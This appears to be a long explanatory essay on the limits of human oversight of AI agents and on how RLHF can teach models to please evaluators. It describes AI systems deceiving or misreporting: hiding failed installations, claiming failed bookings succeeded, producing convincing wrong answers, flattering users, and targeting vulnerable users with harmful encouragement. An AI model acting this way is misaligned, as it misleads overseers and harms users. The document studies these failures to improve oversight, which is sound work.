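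Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It promotes auto mode as a way to let agents run for longer, and reports about 25% more code changes from business customers who adopted it. The company also designed the comparison and published it in its announcement of the new default. Still, it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

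Data from real sessions point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work. A language model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data.

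### Many small approvals or a few large ones

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the prompts concern safe actions, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The evidence for carelessness comes from the planted commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan usually comes once per task, before there is much to read, and describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with her own goal. A permission prompt shows one command out of dozens, often one that makes sense only to someone who has followed the earlier steps. Reviewing a plan is also the kind of early, low-effort check that does well in Luo and Ding's model.

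The contrast doesn't show that people catch a larger share of errors in plans. Plans may contain more to object to, and a user might reject a sound one because she has changed her mind or prefers another approach. An experiment would settle this by planting a serious flaw in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many people notice. Even when a user approves a good plan, the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

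Too many prompts can also lead people to stop checking altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. Asking for approval of every action may therefore leave people with less oversight than asking about a few important ones.

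### What experienced users do

People seem to supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

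In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That could be a better use of attention, because it replaces many routine decisions with a few interventions. But manual approval was the default at the time, and Anthropic cautions that some of the change may just reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences.

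These data can't show whether the new strategy works better, because they don't measure results. If every interruption stopped a bad turn, an interruption rate of 9% would mean that users stopped most of the bad turns if 10% of turns were bad, but fewer than a third if 30% were. Many of the interruptions might also have stopped work that was going well. The rise in interruptions may partly replace refusals, since a user who refuses a command at a prompt corrects the agent without interrupting it.

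Experienced users also differ from beginners in other ways. People whose early sessions went badly are less likely to reach their 750th, so those who remain have more reason to trust the agent. Experienced users may also give it different tasks or use a newer model. A better test would randomly assign people of similar experience either to approve each step or to monitor and interrupt, then count the undetected errors in the finished work.

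### When there is more work than people can review

Even a careful reviewer loses control if work arrives faster than she can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

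The company approached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and their total number had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
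| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had produced earlier, it now produced about 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did not review less in total, but the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read carefully before approving without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

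Code quality did not measurably decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss security flaws, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. They also don't show whether much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or the automated reviews caught what people would have caught.

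This was one company with a generous AI budget and many new code repositories, and the review figures show a trend without a comparison group. Still, they show that a company can meet its productivity target while people review a shrinking share of its code, because the number of merged pull requests does not indicate who reviewed them.

### What supervision does to the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues trace several difficulties of overseeing automated systems through decades of research. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Anchoring has a similar effect, because people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its decision before forming their own.

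People who oversee an AI system can also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what it means. A developer who writes code herself knows which files she changed and why, but one who watches an agent do it has to reconstruct this from the trace, usually after something has gone wrong. Researchers who studied earlier automated systems call this being "out of the loop". The person has nothing to do for long periods and then has to intervene quickly in a situation she has not been following.

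Over a longer period, people may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. As a system handles more of the routine cases, they get less practice, but the cases left to them are the rare, difficult ones that require the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies. A tester who has clicked through 50 prompts may recover after a break. A developer who has not debugged a payment system for two years needs practice, and a beginner who has always delegated the work may never have learned how to do it.

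Automation bias and loss of awareness are well established in research on earlier automated systems and decision aids, but the evidence on lasting loss of skill is thinner. It includes an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI to examine patients, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. Their evidence on AI agents comes largely from developers' own accounts and early studies of how developers review code. Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", is therefore a plausible extension of older findings. To test it directly, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and measure whether they get worse at catching errors.

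### Tired approval as training data

Approvals people give when they are tired could also make later AI systems harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues sketch a loop in which developers count these approvals as successes and train on them, which produces plans that are even easier to approve without thinking.

The figures from Claude Code show how misleading such data could be. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its users stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the rest, the log will record about 86 of the dangerous actions as approved. Only about 14 of the roughly 311 stopped actions will be dangerous. A developer who rewarded approved actions and penalised stopped ones would therefore reward most of the dangerous actions and penalise mostly harmless ones.

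But the loop arises only if tired people favour a certain kind of output, such as fluent plans whose weak points are hard to spot. If they approved good and bad plans at random, their errors would only weaken the training signal, as randomly flipped labels do.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but they don't present a case in which it has happened. Some steps in the loop are supported by evidence. Developers train models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond, and the testers' detection rate fell in longer sessions. Evidence is missing on whether developers train on tired users' approvals without checking them, and whether the resulting models become easier to approve without becoming better. To look for the second effect, Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its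 user shows signs of fatigue.

### Remedies and objections

Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would use human attention more selectively. An agent could complete a logical unit of work and present all its changes at once, so the person can judge how they fit together. People could set limits in advance that let the agent take routine actions freely but require approval for consequential ones. Software could check whatever doesn't need human judgement.

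For the decisions that remain, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, meaning steps that make a person stop and think. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" This should make her less likely to anchor on the agent's recommendation, but it takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

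Employers could also measure how well oversight works by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches, as airports do when they test the staff who screen luggage. Anthropic's experiment used the same method. If the detection rate falls, employers could respond with a break, a change of task or more training. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing more carefully.

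Other proposals would change the job itself through enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The overseer should not benefit personally from approving the work, and her employer should not reward her for how much she reviews. The company that He and colleagues studied had set a target for the amount reviewed.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference is real, but their argument doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Claude Code's users have already changed how they supervise it, though the data don't show whether they have become better at it.

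A second objection is that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that a person has to be alert and knowledgeable to use an explanation, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the web-agent study, a clearer interface raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors, which supports this argument. A better display also can't give a reviewer more time or expertise.

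The third objection is that well-aligned systems won't need vigilant human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no current system is reliable enough to justify this assumption, and that training on human preferences can't fix that if the people giving feedback are inattentive. They want developers to check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality.

Automated approval avoids some of these problems but may worsen others. A classifier like Anthropic's removes most of the prompts that wear people out, and in the experiment it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It returns control to the user mainly when the agent is stuck, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have looked at the work for hours, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Reviewing work in complete units and practising without AI might keep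 users better prepared, but Mitchell and colleagues present no trial of either with people who supervise agents.

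## Why might a system learn to please its overseers instead?

People miss mistakes when they are tired or their displays are uninformative, and a system may learn to make more of the mistakes they miss. The usual explanation is that training rewards the evaluator's approval, which differs from quality wherever she errs, so outputs that exploit her errors become more common even if the system has no intention to deceive. The strength of this argument depends on whether fooling the evaluator is easier than doing the work well.

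### Accuracy or polish

Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of correct answers and a share q of wrong ones. If a share a of a model's answers is correct, then

approval = 0.95a + q(1 − a)

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, and its judge approves every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. The model's approval rate is then 64%. Training could raise this figure by making more answers correct or by making the wrong ones more convincing.

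| | Accuracy | q | Approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.10 | 61% | 7% |
| More correct answers | 70% | 0.10 | 69.5% | 4% |
| More convincing wrong answers | 60% | 0.60 | 81% | 30% |

The polished model gets the most approval although it is no more accurate than before. But polishing raises approval more than the ten-point gain in accuracy does only if it lifts q above about 0.31, where 0.57 + 0.4q equals 0.695. If the evaluator is careful enough to keep q at or below 0.2 however polished the answers are, training favours accuracy.

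Each extra point of accuracy earns the model 0.95 − q points of approval, where q is the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts. An evaluator who already accepts many wrong answers therefore gives the model less reason to be accurate, and less additional polish is needed to earn the same approval as a gain in accuracy. In the web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using the existing interface accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. With evaluators like these and a model that is right 60% of the time, raising q by about 12 points would earn as much approval as ten points of accuracy. With the evaluator in the example, q would have to rise by 21 points.

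The incentive also changes as training proceeds. Once q has reached 0.60, ten more points of accuracy add only 3.5 points of approval, compared with 8.5 at the start, so a model that has learned to convince people gains less from becoming more accurate. High accuracy, in turn, reduces the gain from convincing people. A model that is right 90% of the time has few wrong answers to make more convincing, and it would have to raise q by 8.5 points to gain as much approval as it would from one more point of accuracy.

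One reply to the incentive argument is therefore that accuracy will often be the easier way to win approval, at least on tasks the model can learn to do. Researchers could test this by training a model on increasingly difficult tasks, using an answer key that neither the model nor the evaluators see. If the reply is right, q should hardly change on tasks the model can learn, and should rise, if at all, on those it can't. If polish is generally easier than accuracy, q should rise on the learnable tasks too. Even a favourable result would be only limited reassurance, because people tend to give more capable systems harder work, which is also harder to check.

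### Selection without intention

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism for one kind of catering, which is agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They start from the ideal solution to RLHF with a drift penalty of strength β, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score from the reward model. A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller β, lets training push harder towards high scores. If a share p of the model's answers agreed with the false belief before training, the share changes by

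p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m_correct is the average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common whenever m_agree is larger than m_correct. The formula contains nothing about what the model knows or wants.

Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user's mistake, and each scores one point more than any correction. With β = 1, training raises that share to 54%. If only 1% had agreed at the start, the share would rise to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident in its knowledge, whatever the user believes. But this protection is limited, since with β = 0.2 the same formula raises the share from 1% to 60%.

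Average scores can also give false reassurance. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, and light training (β = 5) makes them more common. Stronger training (β = 1) favours the few high-scoring agreeing answers so heavily that agreement becomes more common. Something similar happens if, instead of training the system, a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

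In this analysis, the bias in the reward model comes from people's comparisons, and training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. To apply the penalty, someone has to identify the answers that agree with a false belief. This is feasible when a user has stated an opinion, but much harder when the problem is a bug that no evaluator noticed.

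The formula also suggests that capability matters, because training can only make an answer more common if the model sometimes produces it already. A more capable model can produce a wider range of convincing answers and fit them to the person, perhaps reassuring a beginner and citing sources to an expert. Catering could therefore begin with training favoring answers that happen to please overseers, then become more targeted as models improve.

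### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Evaluators often judge work they have only partly seen. People who use ChatGPT to search the web, for example, rate its answers without seeing everything it read. Lang and colleagues model what RLHF does in such cases. In their model, the agent knows the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. When she compares two runs, she forms a belief about what happened in each and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief. The developer then trains the agent as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, this selects the agent whose work looks best to her on average.

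For any run, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate its value, so

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent with the truly best one. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best agent and the evaluator overestimates it by more. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it by less than the best agent but its work is worth less. An overjustifying agent gives up real value to make a good impression, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

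In the paper's main example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. It earns another 10 points if CUDA installs and loses 5 if the installation fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but then it loses one more point if the installation fails. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

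| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, even though the evaluator is already suspicious of silent logs. She values a visible failure at −4 but a silent log at −2, because she thinks that half of the silent logs conceal no failure. RLHF keeps selecting the agent that hides errors as long as the probability she assigns to a concealed failure is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. With r = 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure before RLHF selected the honest agent.

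Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 point, compared with −2.5 for a logged attempt at CUDA. But if the log shows no attempt and the evaluator is 90% sure that the agent hid a failed one, she values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then selects an agent that attempts the installation and logs the likely failure, which is an example of overjustification.

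Lang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an agent selected by RLHF must show at least one of these two failures if it is not truly best and RLHF would not select the truly best agent. The proof assumes that the state of the environment fully determines what the evaluator sees. The selected agent looks better than the best agent but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. By the equation above, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best agent. More overestimation combined with a better appearance is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true value is overjustification.

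The theorem doesn't show that a partial view always corrupts training, because the work that looks best may also be best. It also doesn't show how much value is lost, or that training with limited data will find the agent that looks best. It assumes that people form beliefs about the entire run and calculate expected values, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the agent tended to behave would judge it correctly on average without seeing anything, so the failures require wrong expectations as well as missing information.

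If the developer knows how the evaluator interprets what she sees, training can take this into account. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best agent, while the adjusted version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. Some of the problem remains. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her choices can't reveal how she values that difference.

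### Predicting what a person would say

An evaluator could ask the system about whatever she can't see, but she would then have to train it to answer honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

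People can label the reporter's answers only in cases they understand, and two different reporters would fit those labels. The "direct translator" answers according to what the AI represents about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. But when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

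Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the direct translator matches 980 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Without mistakes, both match every label, and the outcome depends on which one training happens to produce.

Better-informed evaluators help, but only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, while one that simulates an observer who checks every trick a person might think of would get them right. Even that reporter would miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

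A second reply to the incentive argument is that the human simulator has to model how people reason, including their errors, while the direct translator only has to look up what the AI already represents. Developers could try to exploit this by penalising reporters that are complex or need a lot of computation. But the difficulty of simulating a person stays roughly fixed as AI systems grow, while translation may become harder as a system's model of the world becomes larger and less like a person's. Burns and colleagues' warning that human errors may be easy for strong models to imitate also applies here.

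Later proposals ran into similar problems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator would mostly ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

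These are worst-case arguments, so each counterexample shows only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

Researchers could test whether models are less likely to learn to please their overseers when the overseers' errors are harder to predict. They would plant two kinds of error in the labels at the same rate. Some would follow a simple rule, such as marking any confident answer as correct, and others would follow a complicated one. The researchers would then train models of several sizes and test them on new cases where the researchers know the truth but the labellers would be wrong. If the difficulty of prediction protects against learning to please overseers, models should copy the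 simple errors sooner, and only the larger models should copy the complicated ones. If models of all sizes copied both kinds equally well, the protection would be weak.

### Checks the system cannot anticipate

Developers can also change the incentive by varying how they evaluate the work. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. In the earlier example, suppose the developer fully checks a random share of answers, and a full check catches every wrong one. If the model only loses its approval for a caught error, she has to check about 55% of answers before the more accurate model outscores the polished one. If each approval earns one point and each caught error loses ten, she has to check just under 10%. Such a harsh penalty might also teach the model to avoid difficult questions.

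Random checks should make the unchecked answers more accurate too, but only if the model can't tell which answers the developer will check. If it can, accuracy should improve mainly on the checked answers, and the developer would overestimate the accuracy of the rest. An experiment could distinguish these cases by comparing the checked answers with a hidden sample that played no part in training.

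Delaying the evaluation gives mistakes time to come to light. A developer who waits a month to rate the repair of the online shop knows whether customers have complained about double charges. But delay slows feedback and makes it harder to tell which of the agent's actions caused the result. It also doesn't help with errors that stay hidden. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who puts a fake screen in front of the camera. If the screen later rips, a patient observer learns of the theft, but a more competent thief makes sure the screen never rips. If delay changes the incentive as expected, an experiment should find fewer errors of the kind that surface within the waiting period and no reduction in the others.

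### How much should an overseer see?

Lang and colleagues' analysis supports showing evaluators more. In their model, if an evaluator sees everything, her comparisons provide all the information about her preferences that training needs, and both failures disappear. But the model assumes that what she sees depends only on the state of the environment. An agent that writes its own summary also chooses what to tell her, so it can use the summary to persuade her as well as inform her.

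In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano defines an "attack" as a series of messages that makes an overseer stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might convince her to sabotage the work she is supposed to protect. He considers a system in which many copies of an overseer work on a problem together. He points out that adding copies doesn't help against such an argument, because ten copies of the same person would all fall for it.

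Discussions of this design distinguish high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer can look at a whole task, reading as much as she can in 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only small pieces drawn from a limited set of possible inputs, and passes the rest on without looking at it.

Limiting the inputs makes it possible to test most of them in advance. Christiano estimates that ten people, each generating a query every 30 seconds, could produce about two million a year, and that deliberately searching for weak points would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10⁸) queries contained no attack, but not 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and more than 10³⁰ possible eight-word ones, so his estimate would put the limit of safe input somewhere between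 two and eight words. The estimate is his intuition about careful, well-briefed people, and no experiment supports it.

The drawback of this safety is that nobody sees the whole task. In Christiano's example, a sentence has to be translated, but no translator may read all of it. The translation gets worse, and eventually the overseer can only offer advice like "consult a dictionary". Similarly, a reviewer who sees ten lines of the online shop's code at a time may never discover what happens when two customers pay at once. Steps that look harmless separately can also combine badly. For example, one overseer might work out what the user wants and another might choose the best action to achieve it, without either noticing that the first answer was only a guess.

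An overseer who sees more can judge more, but the system also has more ways to influence her. In an invented example, a reviewer with a narrow view approves 30% of wrong answers of any kind. With a wide view, she approves only 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 60% of those that training has shaped to persuade her. The wide view is better as long as fewer than 40% of the wrong answers are the persuasive kind. A wider view could therefore help with today's mistakes but become a liability with a system trained to win approval through it.

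This is the main theoretical objection to the claim that richer channels always help. It has less force against channels whose content the system doesn't control. Reviewers can learn a lot from hidden tests and payment records that the agent can't edit, and these leave little room for persuasion, whereas a fluent summary may be persuasive but uninformative. Christiano and colleagues would also install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a way around all of them and people would have to keep adding more to protect themselves from their own AI.

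To measure the trade-off, researchers could train one model on the approval of reviewers with a narrow view and another on the approval of reviewers with a wide view, then compare how many errors each group catches in its own model's work before and after training. If manipulation is a serious problem, the reviewers with the wide view should catch clearly more errors before training but lose much of that advantage afterwards. If they keep the advantage, the additional evidence helps them more than the additional opportunity for persuasion hurts them.

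## What evidence is there that AI systems cater to people?

AI systems cater to people. OpenAI has acknowledged that a 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, probably in part because the company trained it on users' approval. The strength of the evidence depends on whose approval the system was trained on. Experiments with simulated users show most clearly that training on approval can produce manipulation, but the researchers gave those users their weaknesses. The best-known experiment with paid evaluators found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, though a partial replication suggests that much of this happened because the model and its reward model lacked the text they needed. Evidence from deployed products involves real users and ordinary business decisions, but companies publish few measurements, so the causes are hard to establish.

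### Wrong answers that convince paid evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a competition problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

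The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

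The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
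|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' true correctness barely improved. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and tested them a little more, so they were not trying less hard. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain the result either.

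The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented evidence irrelevant to its answer. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as precise economic statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program from before RLHF had passed 58%, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

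A probe of the model's internal activations did little better than guessing on the programs in this study, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading output that arises in other ways.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness then rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. They conclude that flaws in the reward had led the other models to exploit human weaknesses. For the question-answering task, however, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an accurate reward, because the new reward also ignored the argument, so training no longer rewarded the model for arguing well. Many of the resulting explanations were unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

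The time limit also matters. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which is somewhat under 4,000 words. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to search the passage for a few relevant lines or trust the model's argument. The result applies to hurried evaluation, which is common in practice, but may not apply to evaluators who have time to check.

### The failed replication

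Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. They first repeated the training on questions with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's model had already picked B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

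The cause was in the training code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could not check quotations or claims about the plot against the story.

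The researchers then gave the full story to both models, using Llama 3.1 as the language model instead of Llama 2, which couldn't take in such long texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the proxy reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

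To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text made a large difference to what the model learned. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This complicates their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original decline, because the newer model or the new prompts must have contributed too.

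This last test also doesn't rule out catering. The researchers looked for cases where reward rose while accuracy fell. But a model could get better at defending its wrong answers without becoming less accurate, and only human evaluators could have shown whether this happened.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the model with the specialised reward model. For programming, they only inspected the data and the code. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Their work was limited by computing resources, since each run with full stories occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

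The original researchers reply that they limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate real evaluators, who often have no time to check an answer against a long document. They say they never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They also say that common training software cuts long inputs short, although they accept that the leading companies may be able to afford training on long texts. The critics object that the paper mentions none of these choices and presents its set-up as standard RLHF.

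The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Hurried evaluators are realistic, and the people in the study were too hurried to read the passages. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. Cutting the story removed the honest way to earn a high score, and that restriction is unrelated to the quality of human oversight.

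The replication does not overturn the finding that human evaluators approved many more wrong outputs after RLHF, but it is now in doubt whether ordinary RLHF would have produced such outputs. The criticism affects the programming result less, though that result is based on ten students and a reward that the researchers wrote to resemble human testing.

### Enough information to be right

The dispute bears on the argument that training favours doing the work well or persuading the evaluator, whichever is easier. In most of the original cases, the model had no way to determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. A correct answer therefore added almost nothing to the reward, while a better argument still increased it. When both were given the story, the model learned to answer correctly.

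Developers can check separately whether the system had the information it needed to do the task and whether the evaluator had the information to notice if it didn't. An agent repairing the online shop without access to the payment logs can only guess why customers pay twice. If the person reviewing the repair can't see the logs either, she can't tell a plausible guess from a real diagnosis, and training on her approval will reward both.

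Chandna and colleagues restored the full text to the language model and the reward model at the same time, so their experiment can't show which model's missing information did more damage. A follow-up could give the story to only one of them. If accuracy rose only when the reward model had the story, that would be strong evidence that steering depends on what evaluators can see. If giving it to the language model alone were enough, the original result would mostly show that the task was impossible without the story.

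### Manipulating simulated users

Users may be easier to exploit than paid evaluators because they reveal so much about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers had the latest version of the model talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

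They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely acceptably. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation that they tested:

- Users in therapy-like conversations described a temptation, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
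- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful got advice that left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the model agreed ever more strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

The booking case resembles the agent in Lang and colleagues' analysis that hides failed installations.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for therapy. They therefore made most users respond well to sound advice and only a small share reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their background. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

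An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time. Everyone else approves of harmful encouragement 5% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 6.7% |
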